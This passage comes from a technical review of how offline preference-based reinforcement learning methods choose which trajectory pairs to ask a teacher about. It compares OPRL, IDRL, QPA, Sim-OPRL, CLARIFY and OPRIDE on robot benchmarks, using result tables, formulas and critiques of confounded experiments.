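With 500 answers, the preference learners in the table differ by up to 18 points, although none of them chose its questions. Switching from step weights to segment weights accounts for 11 points at either budget, and this switch does not change how PAWS learns from the answers. The scores are peaks of smoothed learning curves, so for every method they are higher than an average over the final policies would be.

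With 50 answers, even PAWS was only about 5 points better than copying everything. Taranovic and colleagues found a similar problem with human answers, when ten people each judged 50 pairs on two tasks. On door-open, copying succeeded 74% of the time and PAWS 86%. IQL succeeded only 64% of the time and contrastive preference learning 56%, so with this few answers, using them poorly can give worse results than ignoring them.

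Two other papers at these budgets add little about how to choose questions. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares several learners on LiRE's datasets, all with random pairs. Tu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, report averages on D4RL locomotion tasks of 71.7 for OPRL and 73.3 for IQL with an ordinary learned reward. This small difference doesn't show that disagreement chose worse questions, because they copied the two averages from different papers and describe OPRL only as IQL with an ensemble of reward models, without showing that the questions differed.

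### Learner or questions?

Most of the variation in these results comes from the learner. On the eight medium-replay tasks, switching from random questions to disagreement changed the average by at most about 2 points, including any effect of the change in ensemble size. With the same 500 answers to random questions, training the reward model longer added 16 points and using the linear formula added 13. Ranked lists are the main evidence that the way questions are arranged can matter a lot, but their gain can't be separated from the effect of extra training.

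These figures don't divide the spread in results into fixed shares, because how much a question helps depends on the learner. If a reward model ends up no better than zero rewards, every query rule looks equally useless. Disagreement's best result on these tasks came with the linear formula, which also improved the policies trained on random pairs. So disagreement may help more with a well-trained reward model than the main comparison suggests, but none of these studies changed only the questions for such a model at 500 answers or more. Yang, Hu and colleagues kept the learner fixed with a budget of ten answers and reported little improvement from disagreement.

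## Choosing questions by their bearing on the best policy

Choosing questions by disagreement brings only small gains, possibly because the rule selects pairs on which the reward models differ, whatever behaviour those pairs show. It can therefore select questions about behaviour that no good policy would produce. For example, a robot arm can learn to push a block to a marked spot without anyone judging whether knocking it off the left edge of the table is worse than knocking it off the right. Several groups have proposed rules that favour questions whose answers could change the policy.

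### Four actions and a dead end

In the appendix to *OPRIDE*, Yang, Hu and colleagues illustrate the objection with four actions. Two of them, a₁ and a₂, lead to a dead end, and their rewards could lie anywhere between −1 and 1. The other two, a₃ and a₄, have a known reward of 0 and lead to states with a high return. A rule that chooses the pair with the most uncertain difference in reward will compare a₁ with a₂, but the answer doesn't help find the best policy, which takes neither action.

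OPRL's vote rule has the same problem. Suppose the rewards of a₁ and a₂ are independent and uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. The reward models then split about evenly on the five of six possible pairs that include a₁ or a₂. They all give the same answer on the remaining pair, a₃ and a₄, so the rule always selects a question about a dead end.

The argument depends on how high the later return is. Taking a₃ is worth 0 + γV, where V is the return from the next state. The dead-end actions a₁ and a₂ can each earn up to 1, so the learner can dismiss both only if γV is known to be greater than 1. If γV were 0.5, the chance that a₁ or a₂ is the best action would be 1 − 0.75², or 44%, and their rewards would be worth learning about.

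The example also contains no useful question, because no answer could improve the policy if a₃ and a₄ are equally good. Disagreement can waste an answer only if something else useful remains to be learned, such as which of the later states is better. Segments long enough to show those states would let the reward models disagree about them too. The four rewards in the example are also separate numbers, whereas an answer changes a neural network's output in many states at once. A question about a dead end might therefore improve the learned reward in other states.

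### Comparing candidate policies

*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot that collects food for a person. The robot can take only four steps, and walls block some routes. It can ask how much the person likes each of four foods. Only two routes could be the best. Both pick up the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn. A rule that tries to learn every reward equally well would ask about all four foods.

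Their method, IDRL, generalises this by comparing the returns of policies. If f^π(s) is the expected discounted number of visits to state s under policy π, then the returns G of two policies differ by

$$G(\pi_1) - G(\pi_2) = \sum_s \big[f^{\pi_1}(s) - f^{\pi_2}(s)\big]\, r(s)$$

A state that both policies visit equally often drops out, as the cherry does. IDRL keeps a probability distribution over reward functions. It draws several functions from this distribution and trains a policy for each, which gives a set Π of candidate policies. It then finds the two candidates whose difference in return is most uncertain, and asks the question q whose answer y would provide the most information about that difference:

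$$\pi_1, \pi_2 = \arg\max_{\pi,\pi' \in \Pi} H\big[G(\pi) - G(\pi') \mid D\big], \qquad q^* = \arg\max_q I\big(G(\pi_1) - G(\pi_2);\, y \mid q, D\big)$$

Here H is entropy, I is information gain and D is the set of answers so far. Lindner and colleagues considered choosing questions to identify the best policy instead, but that could use answers to distinguish between policies with almost the same return.

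IDRL's clearest results come from a corridor in which a simulated robot has to move forward and stop at a goal. The teacher gave single clips a numerical rating instead of comparing two, and the clips came from a fixed exploration policy that travelled the whole corridor. Regret is the return lost relative to a policy trained on the true reward. After 20 ratings, regret for a swimming robot was 2.4 with IDRL, 11.8 with random clips and 13.3 with clips chosen for information about the reward. For a four-legged robot, the figures were 2.2, 15 and 17.2. Choosing clips for information about the reward did no better than choosing them at random. IDRL first asked about clips near the start and moved along the corridor as its policy improved. It found better policies without always learning a more accurate reward overall.

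This method needs more computation than the simpler rules, with a run taking about 40 hours instead of two or three. When Lindner and colleagues updated the candidate policies only once, a run took 10 to 20 hours, but regret rose to 7.6 for the swimmer and 12 for the four-legged robot.

The evidence is more mixed with pairwise comparisons and neural-network rewards. Lindner and colleagues used 1,400 comparisons on each of eight simulated tasks, with five runs per task. On average, IDRL learned faster than random choice or information gain about the reward. It was clearly ahead on Hopper, about level on Walker2d and behind random choice on HalfCheetah. Its comparisons could also include clips from its candidate policies, which weren't available to the other rules. Removing those clips usually lowered its scores, so part of its lead came from the different behaviour they showed.

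IDRL isn't an offline method, because Lindner and colleagues assume that acting in the environment takes few resources. *OPRIDE* applies IDRL's idea offline by comparing value estimates on recorded segments.

### Asking about what the policy does now

A simpler way to keep questions relevant is to ask about the current policy's own behaviour. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) studied this online in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. In their first experiment, a point had to cross a square from one corner to the other, and each method could ask up to eight questions about five-step segments. Random choice and disagreement both tended to select segments from places the current policy no longer visited. Hu and colleagues call this *query-policy misalignment* and propose that it explains why disagreement often does little better than random choice online.

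Their remedy draws both segments at random from the latest N trajectories:

$$\sigma^1, \sigma^2 \sim \text{Uniform}(\text{last } N \text{ trajectories})$$

On most tasks N is 10, whereas the standard implementation of PEBBLE, the online method they build on, keeps 100 trajectories to choose from. The new rule needs only one reward model because it doesn't measure disagreement.

They support the rule with a bound on the error in the current policy's Q-function:

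$$\lVert Q_r - \hat Q \rVert_{d^\pi} \le \frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma} + \alpha$$

Both sides of the bound concern only d^π, the states and actions that the current policy visits. Here ε is the average error of the learned reward and α is the error from fitting the Q-function, both over d^π, so reward errors elsewhere don't appear in it. But the bound covers only how well the learner can evaluate its current policy. To improve that policy, the learner has to judge actions that the policy doesn't yet take.

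Their full method, QPA, had the highest average in all 15 combinations of task and budget that they report. These are five of them, with returns for the first four tasks and a success rate for the last. PEBBLE and its extension SURF both chose questions by disagreement:

| Task | Answers | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 100 | 389 | 611 | 803 |
| Cheetah, running | 100 | 521 | 462 | 653 |
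| Quadruped, walking | 1,000 | 491 | 458 | 670 |
| Humanoid, standing | 10,000 | 385 | 333 | 467 |
| Opening a door | 3,000 | 80% | 50% | 84% |

On the robot-arm tasks, QPA's lead over PEBBLE was much smaller than the spread across QPA's five runs. QPA also trains the policy more often on recent experience and makes 20 shortened copies of each answered pair, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of how it chooses questions.

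Two other experiments come closer to doing so. In the first, adding only the new rule to PEBBLE gave considerably better policies on three walking and running tasks. In the second, Hu and colleagues kept the rest of QPA but drew 20% or 50% of the questions from the whole store of past behaviour, and performance fell on their locomotion tasks. They chose questions at random within each source, so this is good evidence that, in online learning, questions about recent behaviour are more useful than questions about old behaviour.

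A fixed dataset contains no recent behaviour to ask about, and OPRL doesn't train a policy until it has collected all the answers. An offline version would have to train a provisional policy between questions and look for recorded segments that resemble that policy's behaviour. Hu and colleagues already measure this resemblance as the log-probability that the policy assigns to a segment's actions. But the provisional policy may be poor after the first few answers, and questions about its behaviour may then have little bearing on the best policy.

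### Questions about simulated behaviour

Even a perfect rule can't ask about behaviour that is missing from the recording. Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, remove that limit. Their method, Sim-OPRL, uses the recording to train a *dynamics model*, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. It then asks about trajectories simulated in that model:

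1. Train an ensemble of five dynamics models on the recording.
2. Train five reward models on the answers so far.
3. For each reward model, train a policy inside the learned dynamics, with a penalty wherever the dynamics models disagree.
4. Simulate ten trajectories from each of these candidate policies.
5. Ask about two trajectories τ₁ and τ₂ from different policies on which the reward models disagree most, then return to step 2.

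The measure of disagreement is the largest gap between any two reward models' predicted probabilities:

$$u(\tau_1,\tau_2) = \max_{i,j}\big|P_i(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) - P_j(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2)\big|$$

Sim-OPRL therefore still chooses questions on which its reward models disagree, but only about behaviour that at least one of them scores highest. The penalty in step 3 keeps Sim-OPRL away from states that the dynamics models can't predict.

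A five-state example shows what simulation adds. The recorded data cover two paths, and both pass through a state with a negative reward. That state's reward cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, so we learn little about it from comparing them. Sim-OPRL can simulate a path that avoids the state and compare it with one that doesn't. It needed about 4 answers, while choosing questions by disagreement over recorded trajectories took 30.

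Pace and colleagues ran random choice and disagreement with the same learner, which makes this one of the cleaner comparisons of query rules. The table shows how many answers each rule needed to get within 20 points of the best policy on a 100-point scale, averaged over six runs:

| Environment | Random | Disagreement | Sim-OPRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-state example | 32 | 30 | 4 |
| Grid world | 105 | 66 | 49 |
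| Four-room maze | 92 | 53 | 41 |
| halfcheetah-random | 108 | 71 | 50 |
| halfcheetah-medium | 63 | 49 | 36 |
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | 47 | 45 | 30 |
| Sepsis treatment | Not reached | 642 | 225 |

These are also some of the best offline results for disagreement. It reduced the number of answers needed by 34% to 42% on the grid world, the four-room maze and halfcheetah-random, and by 22% on halfcheetah-medium, but by almost nothing on the five-state example and halfcheetah-medium-expert. Sim-OPRL reduced the number by a further 23% to 33% on the grid world, the maze and the three HalfCheetah datasets, and 65% on sepsis, a simulation of intensive-care patients.

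With 30 answers on halfcheetah-random, the scores were 17 for random choice, 47 for disagreement and 49 for Sim-OPRL. On the medium data they were 43, 63 and 69, and on medium-expert they were 57, 72 and 80. At this budget, most of the improvement over random questions came from choosing questions by disagreement, with or without the simulated trajectories.

Sim-OPRL may lead partly because it has more pairs to choose from. To save computation, Pace and colleagues let the disagreement rule choose each question from only 45 recorded pairs, while Sim-OPRL's five policies, with ten simulated trajectories each, give up to 1,000 pairs from different policies. Sim-OPRL's trajectories are also both new and close to what a good policy might do. Choosing recorded trajectories that resemble the candidate policies would separate these two effects, but none of the methods tested does this.

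The theory has a similar gap. Pace and colleagues bound how far the learned policy falls short of the best one. The part of the bound due to reward errors shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of answers. For recorded trajectories, this part has an extra factor, αC, where C is large when the recording contains little information about the best policy's behaviour. α is 1 when questions are chosen at random and at most 1 when disagreement is used to choose them. Sim-OPRL's bound has no such factor, but a smaller upper bound doesn't prove that a method needs fewer answers. The argument that α is at most 1 is also doubtful, because it assumes that the chosen pairs are more uncertain than average. They are when the rule picks them, but may not be once the teacher has answered.

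Better questions can't make up for a bad dynamics model. If ε is the permitted shortfall and ε_T is the shortfall that the dynamics model alone causes, the number of answers grows as

$$\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{(\epsilon - \epsilon_T)^2}$$

where δ is the permitted chance of failure. With ε = 20, raising ε_T from 10 to 15 quadruples the number of answers. In the five-state example, both Sim-OPRL and disagreement needed many more answers when the recording was small.

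In these experiments, the true reward function supplied the answers. A person would instead have to watch or read the simulated trajectories, and an inaccurate dynamics model could produce physically impossible motion. Pace and colleagues point out that simulation also has an advantage in medicine, because doctors can compare invented patients without seeing real records.

### Pairs that people can't tell apart

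*CLARIFY* identifies a different problem with choosing questions by disagreement. Even a question about exactly the right behaviour is useless if the teacher can't tell the clips apart, so the method learns which pairs a teacher can probably distinguish.

A network turns each segment into a vector z, and the distance ℓ between two vectors should show how easy the segments are to tell apart. The first training loss pulls together pairs that the teacher skipped and pushes apart pairs that the teacher answered:

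$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{amb}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{skipped}}\,\ell(z_0,z_1) - \mathbb{E}_{\text{answered}}\,\ell(z_0,z_1)$$

This loss ignores which segment won, and with few answers it can overfit. A second loss takes two answered questions at a time, with winners z⁺ and w⁺ and losers z⁻ and w⁻. It moves winners towards winners and losers towards losers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{quad}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(z^+,w^+) + \ell(z^-,w^-) - \ell(z^+,w^-) - \ell(w^+,z^-)\big]$$

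Because it works on pairs of questions, 500 answers provide about 125,000 training examples.

To choose new questions, CLARIFY estimates what share of pairs at each distance the teacher could answer, and keeps candidate pairs at a rate that rises with this share. For example, if there were only two distances, and the teacher could answer 80% of the distant pairs and 40% of the close ones, CLARIFY would keep distant pairs at 13 times the rate of close ones. It then applies the disagreement rule to the pairs that remain, choosing those with the greatest disagreement.

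In the paper's own comparison, with the teacher that skips close calls, CLARIFY's success rate averaged 58% over seven Meta-World tasks, compared with 46% for OPRL with disagreement. When the threshold for skipping rose from 50% to 70% of the dataset's average reward, the averages were 55% and 40%. CLARIFY was ahead on every task at the first threshold, though by only 2 points on peg-insert-side. Its lead was largest on box-close, where it succeeded 29% of the time and OPRL 8%. (In Yang, Hsu and colleagues' 2026 retest, disagreement was slightly ahead.)

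The paper can't show whether disagreement helped, because a method is probably mislabelled in one of its tables. The same comparison appears to give disagreement a 20-point lead over an ordinary reward model, which averaged 25%. It lists OPRL at 57.33% on dial-turn and 61.00% on sweep-into, and the ordinary model at only 14% and 23%. But a separate test of different budgets gives the same 57.33% and 61.00% for the ordinary model with 1,000 answers.

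Asking only the clearest questions didn't work either. When the researchers selected the pairs most likely to be answerable, success fell from 78% to 61% on dial-turn and from 68% to 49% on sweep-into. They suggest that the selected pairs were too similar. The reward models may also have been able to predict many of the answers already, since a difference obvious to the teacher is often easy to learn.

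### The case for learning the whole reward

A reward model that is accurate everywhere can be reused when the environment changes. Suppose someone removes a wall in the food-collecting example and the pear comes within reach. A robot that asked about all four foods can plan a new route without another question. A robot that asked only about the apple and the corn needed two fewer questions in the original layout, but it doesn't know what the pear is worth and may have to ask those questions now.

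Lindner and colleagues concede that their method, IDRL, may not be the best way to learn a reward that has to work in other environments, and they suggest choosing questions for a range of environments instead. They also cite Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's argument that a reward function describes the wanted behaviour more robustly than a policy does. That advantage shrinks if the reward is accurate only where a few candidate policies go.

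Hu and colleagues found that a reward learned this way can differ from the true one. In their navigation task, the learned reward discouraged detours more strongly and left out information irrelevant to the current policy. They consider this an advantage, and with enough answers, a policy trained with QPA ran faster on Quadruped than one trained on the true reward. The learned reward might work less well for a policy that starts somewhere else or has a different goal.

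Changing the algorithm in offline RL could cause a similar problem. Shin and colleagues' results show that AWR and CQL can learn quite different policies from the same dataset and reward model. Questions chosen based on one algorithm's policies may leave the reward untested in states that the other algorithm's policies visit.

A rule based on candidate policies can also fail within a single task. If every reward model undervalues the best route, no candidate will take it, and the rule won't choose questions about it. Disagreement has the same problem. IDRL and Sim-OPRL both rely on the candidates including a near-optimal policy, which is hard to ensure with only three to five policies trained on a few dozen answers.

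Lindner and colleagues, Hu and colleagues, and Pace and colleagues all evaluate each policy on the task that the questions were about, so they do not test whether their rewards transfer. A maze would be enough for a first test. One could ask the same number of questions under each rule for choosing them, move some walls, record new behaviour, relabel it with the old reward models and compare the resulting policies.

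## The ten-question comparison on Meta-World and AntMaze

Yang, Hu and colleagues presented OPRIDE at ICLR 2026 as a way to learn a good policy from far fewer answers. Like IDRL, it looks for questions whose answers could change the policy, but it works from a fixed dataset. Its main experiments allow only ten questions. One experiment changes only the rule for choosing questions, which most of the earlier comparisons did not do.

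### Value functions that disagree about a gap

OPRIDE compares clips using value functions trained on the learned rewards, instead of using the rewards themselves:

1. Train two reward models on the answers so far.
2. Relabel the recording with each model's rewards, and use IQL to train a value function on each version.
3. Ask about the two clips for which the value functions differ most about the gap between them.
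4. Add the answer and go back to step 1, until the budget runs out.

If V₁(τ) and V₂(τ) are the two estimates for clip τ, the rule in step 3 is

$$\arg\max_{\tau_1,\tau_2}\ \Big|\big(V_1(\tau_1)-V_1(\tau_2)\big)-\big(V_2(\tau_1)-V_2(\tau_2)\big)\Big|$$

Yang, Hu and colleagues don't say how they turn the values of a clip's 50 states into one number. Suppose V₁ is 60 for a clip of the arm gripping the block and 10 for a clip of the arm waving in the air, while V₂ is 20 for the first clip and 15 for the second. The gaps are 50 and 5, so the pair's score is the difference between them, 45.

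A reward model scores only the 50 steps in a clip, while a value function also estimates the return that can follow. For example, if a clip ends just as the gripper closes on the block, two value functions can give very different estimates even if the reward models score each step almost the same.

The rule can also favor questions whose answers are predictable. In the same example, both value functions rank the gripping clip higher, so the answer will probably just confirm that ranking. A pair with gaps of 15 and −15 would score only 30, so the rule would pass it over, even though the answer would prove one of the functions wrong. Choosing by the variance of the reward gap has the same problem.

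The rule is also slow for a live session. The value functions train for 10,000 steps before the first question and 10,000 more before each later one than before the last, reaching 100,000 before the tenth and 550,000 in total. A person answering the ten questions would spend most of the session waiting. The first question is close to arbitrary because the reward models have no answers to learn from yet.

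To save computation, the two reward models share every layer except the last. A full run takes about an hour on one graphics card, and using ten models instead of two adds 6 to 18 minutes.

### A lower discount where values are uncertain

After the last answer, OPRIDE averages the reward models, relabels the recording and trains the policy with IQL. It makes one change to the training target, which becomes

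$$r(s,a)+\hat\gamma(s,a)\,V(s')$$

The discount γ̂ is 0.7 for the 30% of steps in each batch where the models' Q-values differ most, and 0.99 for the rest. The lower discount reduces the effect of overestimated values on the target at the uncertain steps. For example, a next state with an estimated value of 50 adds 35 to the target at an uncertain step and 49.5 at any other step.

Lowering the discount for uncertain actions makes the learner more cautious only if the values are positive. With a value of −50, the lower discount gives −35 instead of −49.5, so the uncertain action looks better. The paper's theory assumes rewards between 0 and 1, but preference answers don't fix the zero point of a learned reward, so the effect depends on how the code shifts the reward.

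The change also shortens the policy's effective horizon. If three steps in ten have the lower discount factor, a reward ten steps away counts for 32% of its value instead of 90%. A fixed discount factor of about 0.89 would have the same effect. No experiment includes this comparison, so the benefit could come from the shorter horizon rather than from identifying the uncertain steps.

A smoother version, which lowers the discount further as the estimates spread out, averaged 83.6 over seven Meta-World tasks. The version with a cutoff averaged 83.5, so the exact form of the adjustment seems unimportant.

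Yang, Hu and colleagues also report that lowering the discount scores 37 points higher than penalising uncertain rewards over the same seven tasks. But the scores and spreads for the reward penalty are identical to those of an earlier method, PDS (provable data sharing), with random questions, so the comparison changes the questions as well as the method. When both sides use random questions, lowering the discount leads by 11.5 points.

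### The error bound

For questions about recorded clips, the theory bounds how far the learned policy falls short of the best one, up to a constant:

$$\sqrt{\frac{C^{\dagger}\log(N|\mathcal Q||\Pi|)}{N(1-\gamma)^2}}+\sqrt{\frac{\kappa\, d\,\log(K|\Delta\mathcal R|)}{K(1-\gamma)}}+\sqrt{\frac{C\log(N|\Delta\mathcal R|)}{N(1-\gamma)}}$$

(The appendix leaves κ out of this statement, but the proof uses it.) The logarithms grow slowly with the number of Q-functions, policies and return functions that the learner considers. In words, the three terms are:

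- The error from learning with a finite recording of size N. It is larger if the recording gives little information about the best policy's behaviour (a large C†).
- The error from having only K answers. Here d is the Eluder dimension, roughly the number of comparisons that can each reveal something the earlier ones didn't settle. κ is large if some choices are so lopsided that the answer gives almost no information about the size of the gap.
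- The cost of asking about recorded clips instead of new behaviour. C shows how much more often the best policy visits a state than the recording does, in the worst case.

Only the middle term falls as the number of answers grows, and halving it takes about four times as many.

The theorem only weakly supports the method used in the experiments, because it covers a different algorithm. The algorithm in the proof keeps every return function that fits the answers, finds the policies that are best under at least one of them, and asks about the two policies whose values vary most across those functions. The practical version uses two networks and considers any clips in the recording, whether the behavior they show is good or bad.

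The stated reason for using values is that the optimal value functions often form a much simpler class than the reward functions, with a smaller Eluder dimension. But the bound uses the Eluder dimension of return differences, so it doesn't reflect this advantage.

Yang, Hu and colleagues write that the theory agrees with their finding that about ten answers are enough, but its bound is too loose to support this. With rewards between 0 and 1 and 50-step clips, κ is about 10³⁴ under the Bradley-Terry formula, which makes the bound larger than any possible shortfall, whether there are ten answers or ten million. There is also no matching result showing that choosing questions by disagreement must do worse.

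### Scores on 24 tasks and six mazes

The main comparison covers 24 Meta-World tasks, on data in which 95% of the trajectories are mostly random, and six AntMaze datasets. All the policies were trained with IQL, over five seeds. These are the average normalised scores:

| Data | OPRL, disagreement | Preference Transformer | Preference Transformer with PDS | IDRL | OPRIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
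| Meta-World, 24 tasks | 32.9 | 35.6 | 33.4 | 52.5 | 61.3 |
| AntMaze, six datasets | 27.2 | 50.4 | 51.8 | 52.9 | 56.9 |

On Meta-World, OPRIDE had the highest score on 18 tasks and tied for the highest on one. It beat OPRL by 95 points on push-wall, 76 on peg-insert-side and 72 on sweep. OPRL scored higher on lever-pull (63 to 52) and door-unlock (79 to 71).

Preference Transformer appears to have used random questions, since its scores with PDS match those listed elsewhere for PDS with random questions. It beat OPRL on 15 of the 24 tasks. IDRL came second, which is encouraging for the general idea because it has the same aim but uses a different calculation.

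The AntMaze results are much weaker evidence that the choice of questions matters. OPRL scored zero in every run on both medium-sized mazes, where the other four methods scored between 58 and 73. Those two datasets account for 21 of the 23 points by which OPRL trailed Preference Transformer, which didn't choose its questions. OPRIDE led Preference Transformer by only 6.5 points, and the largest part of that lead came from a maze where OPRIDE's scores had a spread of 12.5.

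### How much OPRL got to choose

As described, OPRL's schedule has one random question and three chosen ones, not the stated ten. The total would be ten if each of the seven networks started with its own random question, making seven random questions and three chosen ones.

Under either reading, disagreement chose only three of the ten questions, while OPRIDE's rule chose all ten. That handicap would be hard for even a very good rule to overcome, and disagreement is particularly unlikely to overcome it because its first choice would depend on networks trained on one to seven answers.

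The learners differ too. The OPRL runs used its published code, with seven networks, while OPRIDE uses two output layers on a transformer, a network that processes a clip as a sequence. Only OPRIDE lowers the discount. The 28-point gap between their Meta-World averages therefore combines at least four differences: the rule for choosing questions, the number of questions it chose, the reward model and the discount.

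### Changing only the questions

A separate experiment on seven Meta-World tasks removes most of these differences. All three versions in the table use OPRIDE's lower discount and differ in how they choose questions:

| Task | Random questions | Disagreement | OPRIDE's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| bin-picking | 71.9 | 78.5 | 93.3 |
| button-press-wall | 77.2 | 67.4 | 77.7 |
| door-close | 72.3 | 88.3 | 94.8 |
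| faucet-close | 59.4 | 48.7 | 73.1 |
| peg-insert-side | 13.8 | 9.7 | 79.0 |
| reach | 83.3 | 86.6 | 88.0 |
| sweep | 28.7 | 18.2 | 78.5 |
| Average | 58.1 | 56.8 | 83.5 |

Choosing questions by disagreement beat choosing them at random on three tasks and lost on four. The standard error of the difference, estimated from its variation across tasks, is about 4 points. Disagreement could plausibly be several points better or worse than random choice on these tasks, but a gain as large as OPRIDE's is very unlikely.

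OPRIDE's rule did best on every task, beating random questions by an average of 25 points. Two hard tasks, peg-insert-side and sweep, account for almost two thirds of the total lead across the seven tasks, and the average lead on the other five is 13 points. IDRL also did well on the two hard tasks, scoring 67 and 73, so two separate methods for finding relevant questions succeeded where random questions mostly failed.

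Relevance to the policy is one explanation, but a simpler one is that OPRIDE's rule finds the good trajectories, which make up only 5% of the data. Value functions are likely to differ most about the gap in value between two clips when that gap is large, as it is between a competent attempt and aimless movement. A reward model can learn what success looks like from such a comparison. If this explanation is right, a rule that just picked unusual or purposeful clips might do nearly as well. The paper doesn't report how many of the 20 chosen clips come from the good trajectories. That count would help to separate the two explanations.

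The seven tasks are also somewhat favourable to OPRIDE. Its lead over OPRL averages 36 points on them and 25 on the other 17.

The discount matters about as much as the questions on some tasks. The experiments include no run with OPRIDE's questions and the ordinary discount, but one series on four tasks raises the lower discount to 0.95, which is close. The averages on bin-picking, button-press-wall, door-close and faucet-close are:

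| Questions | Ordinary or nearly ordinary discount | Lower discount of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 53.4 | 70.2 |
| OPRIDE's rule | 71.0 | 84.7 |

The random-question score in the first column is Preference Transformer's. Either change alone adds about 17 points, and both together add 31. The lower discount alone might account for OPRIDE's 11-point lead over IDRL on the seven tasks, since it added 12 points with random questions and IDRL ran with its own published settings.

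### Differences in reward instead of votes

The "disagreement" baseline in this experiment chose the clips on which two reward models differed most about the size of the reward gap, which isn't OPRL's rule. The evidence is a later table in the same paper, which compares OPRIDE's use of value differences with a version that uses reward differences. The reward-difference version has the same scores and spreads as the disagreement baseline above on all seven tasks.

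Zhou and Biyik define ensemble disagreement as the variance in the predicted preference label, which matches the vote in Shin and colleagues' method. The two rules can select quite different questions because the reward difference can be large even when both models agree on the winner.

With only two models, the vote rule would hardly work, because it couldn't rank the pairs the models disagreed on. A fair test would use more models, which would take little extra compute because OPRIDE's models share layers.

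The experiment is good evidence that value differences beat reward differences with ten answers and this learner. It is weaker evidence about the usual disagreement rule. OPRL uses that rule and averaged 47 on the same seven tasks, but its other disadvantages make this figure hard to interpret.

### More answers and other learners

Yang, Hu and colleagues also gave OPRIDE more answers on four tasks:

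| Task | 10 answers | 20 | 30 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hammer | 50.3 | 75.9 | 79.1 | 79.9 |
| coffee-push | 56.7 | 55.3 | 58.9 | 59.5 |
| disassemble | 26.6 | 30.6 | 35.7 | 38.3 |
| push | 50.9 | 76.8 | 82.7 | 84.0 |

The average rises from 46 with ten answers to 64 with thirty, but by only one more point with a hundred. Ten answers are too few on hammer and push, where ten more add about 26 points on each task. On coffee-push, the extra answers add almost nothing.

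The OPRIDE paper reports that competing methods need several times as many answers to match OPRIDE on hammer, and that even 20 answers don't help the baseline much on coffee-push. These comparisons use the competing methods unmodified, with learners that differ from OPRIDE's. Measuring how many answers OPRIDE's rule for choosing questions saves would require plotting the same curve for OPRIDE's learner with randomly chosen questions.

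Another comparison shows how much depends on the learner. Over ten Meta-World tasks, Preference Transformer averaged 31 and OPRIDE 67. Inverse preference learning and contrastive preference learning, which have no rule for choosing questions, averaged 56 and 57. LiRE averaged 61. (The paper prints 65.3 for OPRIDE, but the ten scores average 67.3.)

The paper doesn't specify how the questions for those two learners were chosen. If they were random, switching from Preference Transformer to either learner gained about 25 points, as much as OPRIDE's rule gained over random questions in the controlled experiment. Nobody has combined the rule with these learners, so it isn't clear how much of its advantage would remain with a stronger learner.

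### Policies trained without the true reward

OPRIDE comes with the kind of control that preference papers usually lack. On seven Meta-World tasks, Yang, Hu and colleagues trained policies with the three wrong rewards from Li and colleagues' study of survival instinct. The table adds OPRL's scores with ten answers:

| Task | Negated reward | Random reward | Zero reward | OPRL | OPRIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
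| coffee-push | 0.7 | 5.8 | 7.6 | 1.7 | 59.4 |
| disassemble | 10.1 | 16.8 | 9.3 | 8.4 | 26.6 |
| hammer | 22.6 | 46.1 | 38.1 | 16.4 | 50.3 |
| push | 4.6 | 34.4 | 57.5 | 10.6 | 59.1 |
| push-wall | 17.6 | 80.1 | 81.9 | 7.4 | 102.2 |
| soccer | 44.0 | 41.1 | 33.3 | 34.3 | 45.4 |
| sweep | 24.9 | 29.0 | 29.0 | 6.8 | 78.5 |
| Average | 17.8 | 36.2 | 36.7 | 12.2 | 60.2 |

Zero rewards beat OPRL on six of the seven tasks, including by 47 points on push and 75 on push-wall. Even the negated reward beat OPRL on five. Preference Transformer also lost to zero rewards on six tasks, so the problem isn't specific to choosing questions by disagreement.

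OPRIDE beat every wrong reward on every task, but on push and soccer it led by under 2 points, less than the spread between seeds. The clearest evidence that it learned something comes from coffee-push and sweep, where it led the best wrong reward by about 50 points.

Sweep is also the only task that appears in both this control and the experiment that changed only the questions. On Sweep, random questions scored 28.7 and zero rewards scored 29.0, so the answers to ten random questions didn't improve the score. Choosing questions by disagreement scored 18.2, worse than ignoring the answers. For the other six tasks in that experiment, and for AntMaze, the paper reports no zero-reward run, so we can't tell from the scores how much the reward mattered.

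Yang, Hu and colleagues say OPRIDE outperforms training with wrong rewards because their datasets are difficult. Only 5% of their trajectories come from the noisy script alone, whereas all of the trajectories in Li and colleagues' study do. But training with zero reward still gives a score of 82 on push-wall, which seems inconsistent with a difficult dataset.

The results with different numbers of answers make this harder to explain. That table has a column labelled "1 (BC)", where BC presumably stands for behavioural cloning. Its scores can be compared with those for zero rewards:

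| Task | "1 (BC)" | Zero reward |
|---|---|---|
| coffee-push | 2.5 | 7.6 |
| disassemble | 9.3 | 9.3 |
| hammer | 13.2 | 38.1 |
| push | 1.2 | 57.5 |

These scores should be close, because IQL and AWR should both simply copy the data when the rewards are zero. They agree on disassemble and roughly agree on coffee-push, but differ by 25 points on hammer and 56 on push. The paper doesn't explain these differences.

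The label is ambiguous and could mean a policy trained on a single answer. A reward learned from one comparison could easily be worse than no reward. The two sets of runs may also have used different code. According to the main text, the wrong-reward runs used the same offline algorithm as OPRIDE, while according to the appendix, they used Li and colleagues' implementation and settings.

How the policy chooses its actions could also matter. If the random actions in the data point equally often in every direction, they cancel out in the average, which still points roughly where the script would go. A copied policy that always takes the average action could make steady progress, while one that samples from the full range of recorded actions would mostly move erratically.

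How much the ten answers helped on push depends on which explanation is right. OPRIDE's 59.1 shows almost no benefit from them if copying scores 57.5, but a benefit of more than 50 points if copying scores 1.2. OPRIDE's own push score also varies. With ten answers, it is 59.1 in the main results and 50.9 in the table that varies the number of answers.

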